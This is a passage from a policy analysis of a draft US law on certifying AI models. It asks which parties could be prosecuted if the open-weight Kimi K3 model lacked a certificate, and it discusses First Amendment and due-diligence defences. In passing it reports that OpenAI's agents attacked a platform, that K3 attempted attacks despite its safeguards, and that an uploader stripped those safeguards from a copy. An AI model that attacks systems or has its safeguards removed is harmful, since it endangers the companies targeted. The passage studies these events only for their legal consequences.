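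If the limit were no completed attack in ten attempts, K3 would have failed, but a model that succeeds one time in ten would have a 35% chance (0.9 to the power of 10) of passing by luck. With 50 attempts, that falls to about 0.5%. The stronger American models could still get certificates if their safeguards worked, because the public can't download them. This difference in treatment is defensible, since a company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a failure.

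If K3 had no certificate, a US court could consider four groups of defendants:

- **Moonshot.** Publishing the weights to Americans was a deployment. Federal rules let prosecutors serve a summons on a company abroad, but Moonshot could ignore it, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China. Fortune (2026) puts its annual recurring revenue above $200 million, or about $550,000 a day. Because 4% of that is only about $22,000, the maximum fine would be $1 million a day, but the government could collect only from money or property within its reach.
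- **The uploader.** An altered copy is a new deployment, so an uploader in the United States could go to jail for up to a year. One living abroad would be hard to identify and probably impossible to extradite for a misdemeanour.
- **Hugging Face.** The platform has a large American business, and it made both versions available. The federal law that protects websites from liability for their users' posts does not apply to federal crimes.
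- **American companies that use the model.** Fortune reports that the delivery company DoorDash gives simpler work to an earlier Kimi model, and that Cursor used Kimi to help build a coding agent. A company that used K3 in the same way would be deploying an uncertified model in its own business.

These results are the draft's worst, and clause 1 causes them. The company that published the model would be almost impossible to prosecute, while the platform that OpenAI's agents attacked in July could be a defendant. The draft would be hardly fairer to DoorDash, since an ordinary business can't know what a verifier would have found. Clause 1 should cover internal use only by developers and by companies that substantially modify a model. A platform should be guilty only if it leaves a file online after the Secretary has notified it in writing. Cursor would still need a certificate if it substantially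 changed a covered model, which is reasonable because it sells the result.

The uploader's conviction might be overturned on appeal. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and the uploader would argue that the amendment protects weights too. Prosecutors would reply that the law targets what the model can do, not any opinion it expresses. The courts have not settled the question.

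The due-diligence version would treat Hugging Face and DoorDash better without any change to clause 1. Hugging Face could show that it removes dangerous files when someone reports them, and DoorDash could show that it used the model only for harmless tasks. Moonshot would have a weaker case, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its next model, K3.1 Pro, in October. That is a better precaution for open weights than training a model to refuse, since removing the refusals would not by itself restore the ability. But the change came about three months after K3's release, so it would help Moonshot only in a case about the newer model. The uploader would have no defence, because removing the safeguards was the purpose of the copy.

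Under existing law, probably none of the four has committed a crime by publishing, hosting or using K3. Moonshot's reported revenue is also well below the $500 million at which California's heavier duties begin. Prosecutors could charge someone who used the altered copy to hack a company, but to charge the uploader as an accomplice, they would have to prove that he meant to help with that crime.
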